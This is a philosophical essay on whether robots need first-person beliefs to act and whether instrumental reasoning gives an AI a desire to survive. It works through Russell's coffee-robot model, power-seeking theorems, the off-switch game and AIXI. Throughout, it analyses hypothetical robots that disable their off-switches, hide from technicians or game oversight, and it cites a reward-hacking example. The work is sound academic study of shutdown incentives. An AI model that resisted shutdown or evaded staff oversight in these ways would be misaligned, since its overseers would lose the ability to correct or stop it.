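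Copied software makes this argument harder to assess. If all ten delivery robots run the same program, each may use the same symbol, SELF, for itself. An engineer reading a robot's memory would have to know which robot it came from to tell what SELF referred to. Millikan considers a similar case in which everyone shares one mental language and God reads it. She says the self-name might work as an indexical for God, but the people who think with it would not have to look up what it refers to, and neither would the robots.

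Millikan also doubts that an agent's intentions usually represent the agent. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for the hive, because the bees never need directions from anywhere else. Millikan's intentions guide only Millikan, so they don't need to represent her. On this view, unit 7 could act on the bare instruction "disable the switch".

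### A shutdown at noon

Suppose the message says that staff will inspect the panel at 11:50, repair any broken switches, and shut down unit 7 at noon. Unit 7 should therefore disable its switch between 11:50 and noon. At nine o'clock it forms the intention that the switch labelled 7 stop working during those ten minutes. The intention doesn't mention unit 7 as the agent, but the robot also needs some way to register that the ten minutes have begun. If its clock is an hour slow, it will still be waiting at noon, like Perry's professor in his office, even though it has kept its intention and has a true belief about when the shutdown will happen.

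Morgan argues that "now" is essential to action even if "I" is not. He adapts Bermúdez's argument to times, so that the second premise becomes that an agent will not act if she believes that now is not the time her attitudes refer to. For example, someone who wants to go to a meeting at 3pm won't set off if she believes it isn't 3pm.

The sceptics answered Bermúdez by leaving the agent out of the intention. Morgan argues that they can't leave out the time in the same way. The intention didn't need to mention unit 7, because nobody else could act on unit 7's intention. But people form intentions partly so that they can act on them later. Unit 7 has the same intention at nine, ten and eleven, so having it can't explain why the robot acts at 11:55.

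Morgan argues that Millikan's idea of a fixed inner name doesn't help either. The name "@RM" can be used repeatedly because it always refers to the same woman, but an inner sign for "now" would have to refer to 3pm at 3pm and to 8pm at 8pm. Its reference would change with the context, which would make it indexical. If each moment had a new sign instead, no sign would last long enough for the agent to have a stable disposition to act on it.

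Millikan thinks that even "now" is not an indexical in thought. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn of danger, the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. Similarly, the professor's thought that the meeting is starting represents the time of the meeting by occurring at that time. An alarm that went off inside unit 7 at 11:51 could do this too. Morgan would presumably call the alarm indexical, because the same signal would stand for a different time tomorrow. Millikan and Morgan can both agree that the robot needs a signal that comes at the right time and moves the arm.

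Very simple robots might manage without first-person thought. Morgan allows that the time of an intention would explain the time of the action if intentions lasted only a moment and led to action immediately. A robot would fit this description if it disabled its switch as soon as it worked out that it should, but it couldn't delay acting until the inspection finished.

Lewis would count a belief about what time it is now as *de se*. So if Morgan is right, a robot that plans around a noon shutdown has a *de se* belief in Lewis's broad sense, even if it never thinks "I". But a robot that waters the office plants at noon needs the same kind of belief. The need comes from acting on a schedule and has no special connection with self-preservation.

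### What the robots believe and how they work

If unit 7 and the top-floor robot store the same sentence about unit 7's switch, Torre has to find a difference in what the two robots believe, perhaps by arguing that the meaning of a stored sentence depends on what it is connected to. Cappelen and Dever can say that the robots believe the same thing and control different arms. For Millikan, the name "unit 7" may refer to the same robot in both memories, but it is an active self-name only in unit 7. These three views differ about the content of the robots' states, but they are compatible with the same account of how those states function, and on each of them, only unit 7's arm should move.

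Molyneux and Teller count a belief as *de se* because of the action it triggers in the agent's architecture, and they think that function should come first. They accept Lewis's distinction between believing "my trousers are on fire" and believing that the trousers of a man in a reflection are on fire. But they object that he explains the distinction by saying that people ascribe properties to themselves, without explaining what this involves. If a robot ascribes "about to lose power" to some designated robot, we still need to know what makes that a belief about itself.

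Cappelen and Dever object that if "first-personal" just means "able to bring about action", then it is trivially true that action needs first-personal beliefs. But Molyneux and Teller's proposal is narrower. The lottery worker's belief about the winner triggers an action, but they don't count it as *de se*. He is acting to make a certain man rich, which they distinguish from acting to make himself rich. When the basement robot's belief that staff will shut down unit 7 leads it to the panel, that belief is like the lottery worker's. On their account, it becomes *de se* when the robot connects it with the controls for its own wheels and drives into the duct.

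Robbie is therefore a counterexample to the claim that action needs "I" only if his tag "R" doesn't already function as "I". Molyneux and Teller have good grounds to say it does, since the tag guides the movements of Robbie's own body. The sceptics can still appeal to the switch example, where the plan doesn't have to represent the robot at all.

How people act is a separate question, and Cappelen and Dever think only research into the mechanisms in human heads could settle it. For unit 7, engineers could settle it by reading the program. On any of these views, unit 7 might still disable its switch even if they deleted every "I" from its memory, as long as its goal remained connected to its arm.

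## Self-preservation in formal models with no representation of a self

The standard mathematical models of decision-making already describe agents that, like a robot with every "I" deleted from its memory, have no representation of themselves. Russell used one such model in the 2019 debate, when he claimed that an agent rewarded only for coffee would switch off a human who might switch it off. He described the model in words, but it is small enough to solve by hand.

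### Solving Russell's toy problem

In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest expected reward.

Suppose a robot, unit 7, is three moves from the desk, and on each move a human switches it off with probability 0.1. Instead of walking, the robot can spend a move pressing a button that disables the human, though the human may still reach the off-switch first. The robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving with the coffee and nothing for anything else. The model also has a state named Off, in which every action leads back to Off, so no reward ever follows.

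To solve the problem, we start at the end and work backwards. The value of a state is the reward that an optimal policy can still expect from there. Once the human is out of action, the coffee is certain to arrive, so every such state has a value of 1. While the human is still active, the two actions score:

| Distance from the desk | Walk on | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
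| Two moves | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Three moves | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The optimal policy is to press the button immediately, which gets the coffee to the desk with probability 0.9. A robot that never presses the button succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. Walking on has the same value from three moves away as from two, because a robot that walks on from three moves away should press the button on its next move.

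If the human acts with probability *h* on each move, pressing the button now scores 1 − *h* and pressing it one move later scores (1 − *h*)², which is lower for any *h* between 0 and 1. This is why Russell could say "however small". But a robot one move from the desk gains nothing by pressing the button. A robot that discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor *γ* for each move of delay, may also have reason not to press it. Pressing delays the coffee by one move, so it is better than walking straight to the desk only if *γ* is greater than (1 − *h*)². If *γ* is 0.99, *h* must be above about 0.005.

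The numbers and the optimal policy would be the same if we renamed the "Off" state "the cup is broken" and the button "fit a lid", and supposed that an uncovered cup has a 0.1 chance of breaking on each move. A real robot could do something else after the cup broke, but not after losing power. The model doesn't include this difference, because formally the agent keeps choosing actions in Off and they have no effect.

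*Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the 2019 debate, makes a related complaint about labels. For a simple machine with coffee-fetching built in, "kill a human" is just Button A. The English labels encourage readers to imagine a servant that understands the request, and such a servant might also understand that nobody wants it to kill anyone. Commenters replied that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Either way, the toy problem doesn't include any understanding of the request or of what people want.

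### Most reward functions and the off state

Russell's problem has a single reward function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal policies do for most reward functions. (Alexander Turner, the first author, is a computer scientist and not the Turner who defended Lewis's account of desire.)

The main theorem is about where an agent ends up in the long run. A robot might settle in one state for good or cycle among several, and a recurrent state distribution records the share of time it eventually spends in each. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only this distribution matters, because the rewards it collects before settling into this pattern do not affect the average.

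Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from its present state. The theorem has two conditions:

- *D* contains a copy of *D′*, meaning that swapping some states for others turns *D′* into part of *D*.
- The patterns in *D* and *D′* share no states with any other pattern that is best for some reward function.

If both hold, then for most reward functions, ending up in *D* is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in *D′*. Here "most" means that if we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, *D* is the better set under at least as many of the shuffled versions as *D′* is. Turner and colleagues prove this. If *D* also contains a useful pattern outside the copy, the same guarantee does not hold for *D′*.

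Suppose unit 7 can settle at the counter, at the desk, in the charging bay or in Off, each with a different reward. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards, and Off gets the highest in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does best to settle somewhere else. It can pass through the charging bay on its way to the desk, but it can't pass through Off, because it can't leave Off once it enters. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown completely. They apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If we keep the game's rules of movement but replace its scoring, the player still does best to avoid immediate death under most reward functions, although few resemble the original score.

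The theorem covers optimal policies in finite models where the agent always knows the current state. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but do not prove it. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, whereas the theorem counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally.

The result also depends on how the modeller describes being off. Suppose the model has ten states in which unit 7 is off, one for each place where it might have stopped, and ten in which it keeps running in those same places. If all twenty rewards are different, the highest one belongs to an off state in half of the shuffles. The theorem still holds, since the running states contain a copy of the off states, but running no longer has an advantage. With a single off state, the highest reward would belong to a running state in ten of every eleven shuffles.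 An office carries on after a robot shuts down, with or without a stand-in, so a modeller needs some reason to treat every shutdown as the same state.

Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. But an action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time.

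The same numbers can arise for a robot in a building. Suppose the robot, unit 7, can reach three rooms from a landing, but can reach two of them faster through a corridor. The landing gives it more power, but it should go there only if the third room is the best. Shutdown is a simpler case because Off is never a slower route to somewhere else.

### Survival under random desires

Tarsney reaches his result about survival without assuming that the agent collects rewards over unlimited time. His comparison is most useful when one situation offers everything that another does and more, but many pairs of situations aren't like that.

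Suppose coffee, tea or water could end up on the desk, and unit 7 can collect the order from one of two counters. At the upstairs counter, it can rule out any one drink, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/2. At the downstairs counter, it can raise any one drink's probability to 3/5, leaving each of the others with 1/5. A robot that is equally happy with coffee or tea should go upstairs, where it is certain to get one of them, because its best chance downstairs is 4/5. But a robot that wants only coffee should go downstairs, because 3/5 is better than 1/2. So we can't say which counter a robot is more likely to choose without knowing something about how its goals arose. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. He thinks predictions are safer for an agent with a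 good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent with almost any goal would benefit from being able to bring about almost any outcome.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires, represented by a number for each complete way the world might be. He argues that, on this assumption, we should not give better than even odds to Sia choosing what promotes her own survival. He does find that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more options later.

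Gallow and Tarsney probably differ because they treat different things as outcomes. Tarsney idealises by assuming that a surviving agent can get what it would have got by dying, simply by doing nothing. But if desires range over complete worlds, a world with an idle robot differs from a world with a dead one, and a random desire might favour either. Gallow says that in particular decisions a bias towards more choices later may overlap with a bias towards survival, but the two are not the same. An agent that can do more if it survives may have a reason to survive, but surviving doesn't always lead to more choices.

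Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance can lead a robot either to disable its off-switch or to shut itself down. Suppose unit 7 has random desires about only two outcomes, running at the end of the hour and being off. It can disable its switch, shut itself down, or leave the decision to staff, who will use the switch with probability 0.3. Leaving the decision to staff always scores between the other two actions, so it is never the best choice unless the robot is indifferent. Half of all possible desires favour running and half favour being off, so half of these robots would disable their switches and the other half would shut themselves down.

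### The off-switch game

In that example, the staff's decision gives the robot no information about whether it should be running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) studies a model in which the robot can learn something about this from a human's decision.

The robot has an action in mind that is worth some amount *U* to the human. It wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. The payoffs are:

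| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |

If the human lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of *U*, then waiting is worth *p* times the expected value of *U*. As with unit 7's random desires, this is never better than both acting and switching off. But if the human knows *U* and chooses rationally, she will stop the robot exactly when *U* is negative. Waiting then gives the robot all the good outcomes and replaces each bad one with 0, so it is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

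In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

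Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give her an off-switch. In general, the robot has more reason to wait for the human's decision when it is less certain what the human wants and when the human is better at choosing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

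Neth objects that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make the robot stop asking. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value to Alice lies anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if there is a probability *ε* that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, then asking is worth

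0.9 × (1 − *ε*) × 45 − 0.1 × *ε* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*ε*

If *ε* is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. At 2%, for example, if Rob were free to ignore Alice's answer, it would book either way, so hearing the answer would gain it nothing. Deferring is slightly worse than booking without asking, because Rob then has to drop the booking whenever she seems to refuse.

Neth also questions whether AI agents would always value learning. The standard proof that free information can't make an agent foreseeably worse off assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs in the standard way. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or doubts that it will update this way, may sometimes have reason to avoid information.

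These objections don't refute the idea that an uncertain robot has some reason to wait, but they undermine the guarantee that it will let people switch it off, because that depends on the beliefs it starts with. Neth points out that these beliefs may be as hard to specify correctly as the reward function that the off-switch was meant to correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the robot's reasoning in the first person: "If H doesn't switch me off, then a must be good for H". But the payoff table doesn't specify whether the off-switch belongs to the robot making the choice. The same table could describe a dispatcher deciding whether to let staff veto unit 4's next trip. The dispatcher can send unit 4 out without asking, cancel the trip, or let staff decide, and uncertainty about what staff want gives the dispatcher the same reason to let them decide.

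### How information can concern an agent it doesn't mention

Readers see self-preservation in these models because the modeller has assigned the actions and the off state to the same machine. In the toy problem, the actions are a robot's movements, and Off is the state in which that robot has no power. In the off-switch game, the machine that moves first is also the one the human can switch off. If the modeller had mixed up two robots, the mathematics would still have a solution, but the model would describe the office wrongly.

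John Perry's 1986 paper *Thought without Representation* helps explain how such a model can work without a symbol for the agent. When someone looks out of the window and says "it's raining," the statement is true only if it is raining in that place, but no word in it names the place. Perry calls the place an unarticulated constituent of the statement. He then imagines Z-land, a small country whose people have no dealings with anywhere else. They don't need an idea of Z-land to cope with its weather, because the rain they see and the umbrellas they use are always in Z-land. In Perry's terms, their beliefs about rain *concern* Z-land without being *about* it.

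A robot running the solution to the toy problem is in a similar position. If its sensors measure only unit 7's distance from the desk and its commands reach only unit 7's motors, its information is about unit 7 even if it contains no reference to unit 7. Cappelen and Dever's action inventory relies on a similar fixed connection.

The arrangement fails once information arrives about more than one place. If Z-landers also got weather reports by telephone from another country, they would need a way to tell which country each report was about, or they would take umbrellas out on dry days. The basement robot has the same problem, because the office's delivery schedule covers other robots too.

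An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent this problem, because the agent always knows which state it is in and the modeller has fixed which robot its actions move. In a partially observed model, where the agent has to infer the state, the modeller could add a variable for which robot the agent's commands move. Each state would then be a description of the building with one robot marked, which is a centred world. The agent's probability that the marked robot is unit 7 would be the credence *c* from the basement example. A formal model can therefore include a *de se* belief, though Russell's problem doesn't need one.

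### Agents that have to find themselves

Other models do not build in such a connection. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has to learn about its environment from scratch. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition, its computation takes place outside the environment, with which it only exchanges actions for observations and rewards. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but critics worry that an agent built on the same plan might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, because it has no way to represent that its choices depend on that computer.

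In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter treat death as the end of all observations. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Death then works like the Off state, with a reward of 0 forever. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI will try to survive, because no outcome is worse than death. Subtracting 1 from these rewards reverses its behavior. They then lie between −1 and 0, so no outcome is better than death and AIXI will seek it.

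The coffee robot's incentive can be reversed in the same way. Suppose that unit 7, instead of earning 1 for the delivery, loses 1 for every move it makes before the coffee arrives, and loses nothing in Off. From three moves away, its expected loss is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if it walks straight to the desk, and 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 if it presses the button first. The robot should therefore not press the button, and it would gain by being switched off immediately, because the penalties stop at shutdown. Both reward schemes might look like reasonable ways to ask for a quick coffee.

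Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it has survived. Each new observation counts against the hypotheses under which it should already be dead, and it can never observe its own death. This reason for confidence may have little to do with whether someone is about to switch it off.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this kind of agent with one that is part of its environment. Their examples are Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts in. Emmy is made of the same material as the rest of that world, and it can change or destroy her. She also has to reason about this world, which includes her and is much larger than she is.

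A robot in Emmy's position might watch a technician turn a switch and see unit 4 stop moving. To learn anything about its own shutdown from this, it has to expect that turning a different switch would end its own observations, something it has never observed. It needs to identify one machine in its model of the building as the one its observations and decisions depend on. The basement robot made this identification through the belief "I am the one who will be shut down." Russell's model doesn't show that a learning robot could do without it, because Russell made the identification himself when he defined Off.

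### What an optimal policy leaves open

The theorems are about which actions are optimal given a reward function or a set of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help agents reach many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, in the toy problem, pressing the button straight away raises the chance of coffee by 0.171 compared with never pressing it. But if the robot also values leaving people unharmed, and gives the harm from pressing more weight than 0.171 of a coffee, it will not press.

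A robot can do what the theorems predict without having any beliefs about shutdown. An engineer could solve the toy problem on paper and store the answer in unit 7 as a short list of distances and actions, starting with "three moves away: press". Unit 7 would then follow an optimal policy without representing coffee, the human or what the button does. Another robot might store the probabilities and rewards and work out the policy itself, and in the original toy problem it would press the button at the same moment.

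The two robots would behave differently if staff sent a message that the human had gone home. The robot that calculates could set *h* to 0 and walk straight to the desk, while the robot with the list would press the button anyway. So a change in behaviour after the message would be evidence that the robot has something like a belief about the means, but it would not show that the robot wants to survive. The states in which it is still running get their high value only from the coffee, and the mathematics doesn't establish whether a robot that computes that value thereby *wants* to keep running.

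## Whether means-end reasoning creates a real desire to survive

Unit 7 wants the coffee to reach the desk, whoever brings it, and has worked out that the coffee won't arrive if staff shut the robot down first. We would naturally say that the robot now wants to keep running. Some philosophers would take this literally, because they think the reasoning has produced a second desire. Others would say that the robot has only its desire for the coffee to arrive and a belief about how to get it delivered, and that "it wants to keep running" is shorthand for both. Decision theorists can give "I keep running" a score, as they can any other proposition, and treat a high score as a desire.

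All of them expect the robot to disable its off switch while it has coffee to fetch. They disagree about whether it has a desire to survive that could remain once fetching coffee no longer gives it a reason to survive.

### A second desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a rational being that wants one thing and concludes that a second would make it more likely automatically comes to desire the second. This instrumental desire is stronger the more the being wants the first thing and the more useful the second seems. So unit 7 would have a fairly strong desire to keep running when it works alone, and a weak one or none when a good stand-in is waiting.

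Whether this state counts as a desire depends on what desires are. On the most widely held theory, desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Unit 7 qualifies, since it would disable its switch, hide in a duct or do anything else it thought would keep it running. On a rival theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have it and displeasure when one doesn't, and nothing about unit 7 suggests that it feels either. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with whatever drives a creature's reward-based learning. On his theory, a robot rewarded only for delivering coffee would seem to have no desire to survive, even if it protected itself.

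Even on the first theory, the desire for coffee and the belief about the switch might explain everything the robot does. A separate desire to keep running would need effects of its own. It could have them, for example, if the robot remembered to keep running but not why. A woman packing for a trip may remember that she wants to bring an adapter but forget what she was going to plug into it. Similarly, Unit 7 could store "keep running until ten" in a task list and act on it without thinking about coffee again.

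A stored desire can also go out of date. Suppose staff tell unit 7 that a stand-in that never fails has arrived. It files the message with its other information about the fleet but doesn't revise its task list. If someone asked whether the coffee depended on its running, it would answer no. But when a technician approaches, it checks the list and drives into the duct. The robot no longer has the belief that gave it a reason to survive, so its desire to keep running can't simply consist of that belief and the desire for coffee. Acting on the outdated desire is irrational, but people make the same mistake when they carry on with an errand after hearing that it's now pointless.

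### A desire for coffee and a belief

In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Michael Smith (2004) holds that an instrumental desire is just a final desire and a means-end belief, suitably related. The relation matters because someone can have both and fail to connect them, perhaps because they are tired. For Smith, instrumental rationality is a kind of coherence between final desires and beliefs about means. Unit 7 would lack this coherence if it wanted the coffee and knew about the switch but didn't connect the two.

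In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay (2023) reads Smith differently, as saying that practical reason produces a separate desire for the means. Finlay himself thinks no further desire is needed. He starts with a puzzle from Thomas Nagel, who wondered how thirst could move someone not just to drink but to put a coin in a slot. Nagel and Christine Korsgaard concluded that reason must provide the missing motivation. Korsgaard pointed out that we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends and isn't moved to take them.

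Finlay replies that nothing is missing. People often want states of affairs rather than actions. A father may want his children to be happy, which isn't something he can do, and his desire would be satisfied just as well if they made themselves happy. If wanting this involves motivation, he can only be motivated to bring it about. But believing that something is a means to an end is believing that it would help bring the end about. So a person who is motivated towards an end is already motivated towards whatever they believe to be the means. If you ask a thirsty man at a vending machine what he is doing, he will probably say "getting a drink", not "inserting coins".

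An impersonal goal has the same form as the father's desire. "The coffee is fetched" describes an outcome, not an action, and another robot could bring it about. On Finlay's view, if unit 7 wants the coffee fetched and knows that a shutdown would prevent it, it is already motivated to disable the switch. A robot that understood this and wasn't moved at all wouldn't really want the coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions a more general suggestion, that some tendency to take suitable means is part of having a desire. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) also argues that action requires no mental states beyond a desire and an appropriate means-end belief.

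Philosophers who reject separate instrumental desires still have to explain why the robot drives into the duct after the stand-in arrives. They could say it is acting on an out-of-date intention, since intentions are useful partly because we don't keep reconsidering them. But this doesn't explain the case where unit 7 can't reach its switch and the duct is blocked. Unit 7 then can't intend to keep running, but it can still prefer that someone call the technician away, and that preference looks more like a desire.

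Engineers could settle much of this by reading the robot's program. If the program recalculates its plan from the goal every second, Smith's description fits. If it stores subgoals and acts on them until something deletes them, it has a separate state that can persist after the reason for it is gone. The coffee argument works for either design.

### Desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory assigns a desirability to every proposition, not just to actions. A proposition's desirability is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. With Lewis's centred worlds, it is

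Des(*p*) = Σ *C*(*w*, *i* | *p*) × *u*(*w*, *i*)

This is the earlier formula for expected utility, with any proposition *p* in place of the action. Suppose unit 7 is working alone and leaves its switch untouched. "I keep running" has a desirability of 0.9, because a running robot delivers the coffee nine times out of ten, and "I am shut down" has a desirability of 0. Before the robot knows which will happen, the coffee has a 0.63 chance of arriving. Learning that it will keep running would be good news, because it would raise that chance by 0.27, to 0.9.

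With a stand-in of reliability 0.9, both propositions score 0.9, so the robot has no preference for surviving in Jeffrey's sense. If the stand-in never failed, "I am shut down" would score 1, and the robot would find it slightly bad news to learn that it would keep running.

However, high desirability doesn't always give the robot a reason to act. Suppose staff always ring a bell before they use the switch, and never ring it otherwise. For a robot working alone, "the bell stays silent" also scores 0.9. But if unit 7 stuffed the bell with cloth, staff would be just as likely to shut it down, so "I muffle the bell" scores only 0.63. The robot has no reason to muffle the bell, even though it hopes, in a thin sense, that the bell stays silent.

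An agent is also unlikely to store a score for every proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Pollock's estimate for a related case, in which a brain stores preferences between pairs of options. The brain would need at least a billion billion such preferences to encode what three hundred basic desires could encode. More plausibly, an agent, or someone studying it, can calculate desirabilities from a few desires and beliefs. Unit 7's score of 0.9 for "I keep running" therefore does not show whether Unit 7 has a separate desire to survive.

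### Where the "I" comes from

The robot began with a goal that doesn't mention itself, but its conclusion does. It could reason like this:

1. I want the coffee to be fetched.
2. The coffee is more likely to be fetched if unit 7 keeps running.
3. So I want unit 7 to keep running.
4. I am unit 7.
5. So I want to keep running.

The desire in line 3 is *de dicto*, even though it is worded "I want", and a clerk could share it. The desire in line 5 is *de se*, because its object is that *I* keep running. This self-reference comes from the belief in line 4. Sinhababu argues that reasoning can change what someone desires only if one of its premises is a desire. Unit 7's reasoning meets this condition because it starts from the desire for coffee, but that desire doesn't have to be about unit 7.

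Desirabilities show the same thing. Suppose that unit 7 is the only robot staff might shut down, and let *c* be a basement robot's credence in "I am unit 7". The desirability of "I keep running" is then 0.63 / (1 − 0.3*c*).

| Credence in "I am unit 7" | Desirability of "unit 7 keeps running" | Desirability of "I keep running" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
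| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A robot that is sure it is unit 4 learns nothing about the coffee from hearing that it will keep running, so the score stays at 0.63. The more confident the robot is that it is unit 7, the more hearing this raises the score.

If the robot found out that it was actually unit 4, it would stop wanting to keep itself running, at least for the sake of this coffee, but would still want unit 7 to keep running. A robot with a final desire to survive would do the opposite. Smith could accept all this without treating line 5 as a separate desire. He would replace it with a combination of desire and belief, but that combination includes the belief "I am unit 7", so it is *de se* too.

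### Whether the desire can outlast the coffee

LeCun expected a robot's motive for protecting itself to end with the delivery. The robot with the out-of-date task list is an exception, but it still has no final desire to survive. If staff made it consider the stand-in and the task list together, it would delete the entry about protecting itself, provided it was rational. A robot with a final desire to survive would still want to survive after that reminder. If staff never gave the reminder, they could easily mistake an outdated plan for a desire to survive.

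It is harder to see how reasoning could produce a final desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith proposed in the 1990s that believing we would want something if we were rational tends to make us want it for its own sake. So a robot that believed any rational machine would want to survive might come to want survival for its own sake. But the encyclopedia points out that such a desire is hard to distinguish from a desire to do whatever is rational, in which case the robot would want to survive only as a way of doing what is rational. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now rejects his earlier account of how reason can criticise final desires. In any case, the coffee argument has no premise about what a perfectly rational robot would want for its own sake.

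Training is a more plausible route. On Schroeder's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, a baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom for their own sake. Its mother's presence often comes just before both, so reward-based learning can make the baby want her presence for its own sake too, whether or not it understands that she is the cause. A robot's training could work similarly, but it might not produce a desire to survive. Unit 7 never observes itself being off, but it could observe that deliveries fail after a technician approaches. It could then come to want to avoid technicians as an end in itself, and it would keep away from them even when they had come to repair it.

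Thorstad discusses an experiment in which a means appears to have become an end. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it developed a second goal of collecting keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that this would happen to a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game.

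The reply is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right strategy and still follow another. The keys experiment is also weak evidence about survival, because it involved a simple agent in a simple game. It shows that training can produce this kind of change, but not that it usually does, or that it is likely to make survival an end in itself.

### From useful to pursued

Even if unit 7 has a real desire to survive, it may not act on that desire, just as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank although he could use the money. He calls the claim that something would help with many goals Goal Realization, and the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it Goal Pursuit. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but Thorstad denies that it follows. A stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would probably pursue such things far enough to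 disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Most people pursue money, for example, but almost nobody tries to take over the world. Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The coffee argument needs less than Goal Pursuit, since it concludes only that the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains the gap by noting that agents can have many goals. Survival may help an agent achieve one goal but be bad for its goals overall. To predict that an agent will protect itself, we need to know its goals, how much each matters to it and how it settles conflicts between them.

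For example, suppose unit 7 also values leaving decisions about its switch to staff, as much as it values one delivered coffee. If a shutdown would prevent *n* deliveries, the robot gains 0.27*n* − 0.02 coffees by disabling the switch and loses the equivalent of one. The gain is 0.79 for three deliveries and 1.06 for four, so the robot disables the switch only if a shutdown would prevent at least four. Thorstad calls a more extreme version of this problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that achieving a feasible amount of it would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. The calculation assumes that the robot adds up the value of its goals. A robot that refused to override staff for any amount of coffee would leave the switch alone however many deliveries the shutdown prevented.

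Defenders of the argument can reply that it is hard to give a machine the right goals in the right proportions. Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong, and gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Similarly, if staff rewarded unit 7 whenever they didn't see it at the switch panel, it might learn to visit the panel at night. But Thorstad thinks it is much easier to show that training produces small errors like these than the enormous ones a catastrophe would require.

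According to Thorstad, Thornley replies that it would be hard to create agents that always do what we want, and hard to train them specifically not to interfere with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. He adds that the dog doesn't always obey but would not kill him. He argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the moment when a person asks the agent to shut down. A request could change the agent's beliefs, because it suggests that something bad will happen if the agent continues. An agent that cares what people want would also see a difference between resisting a shutdown that someone requested and resisting one that nobody did.

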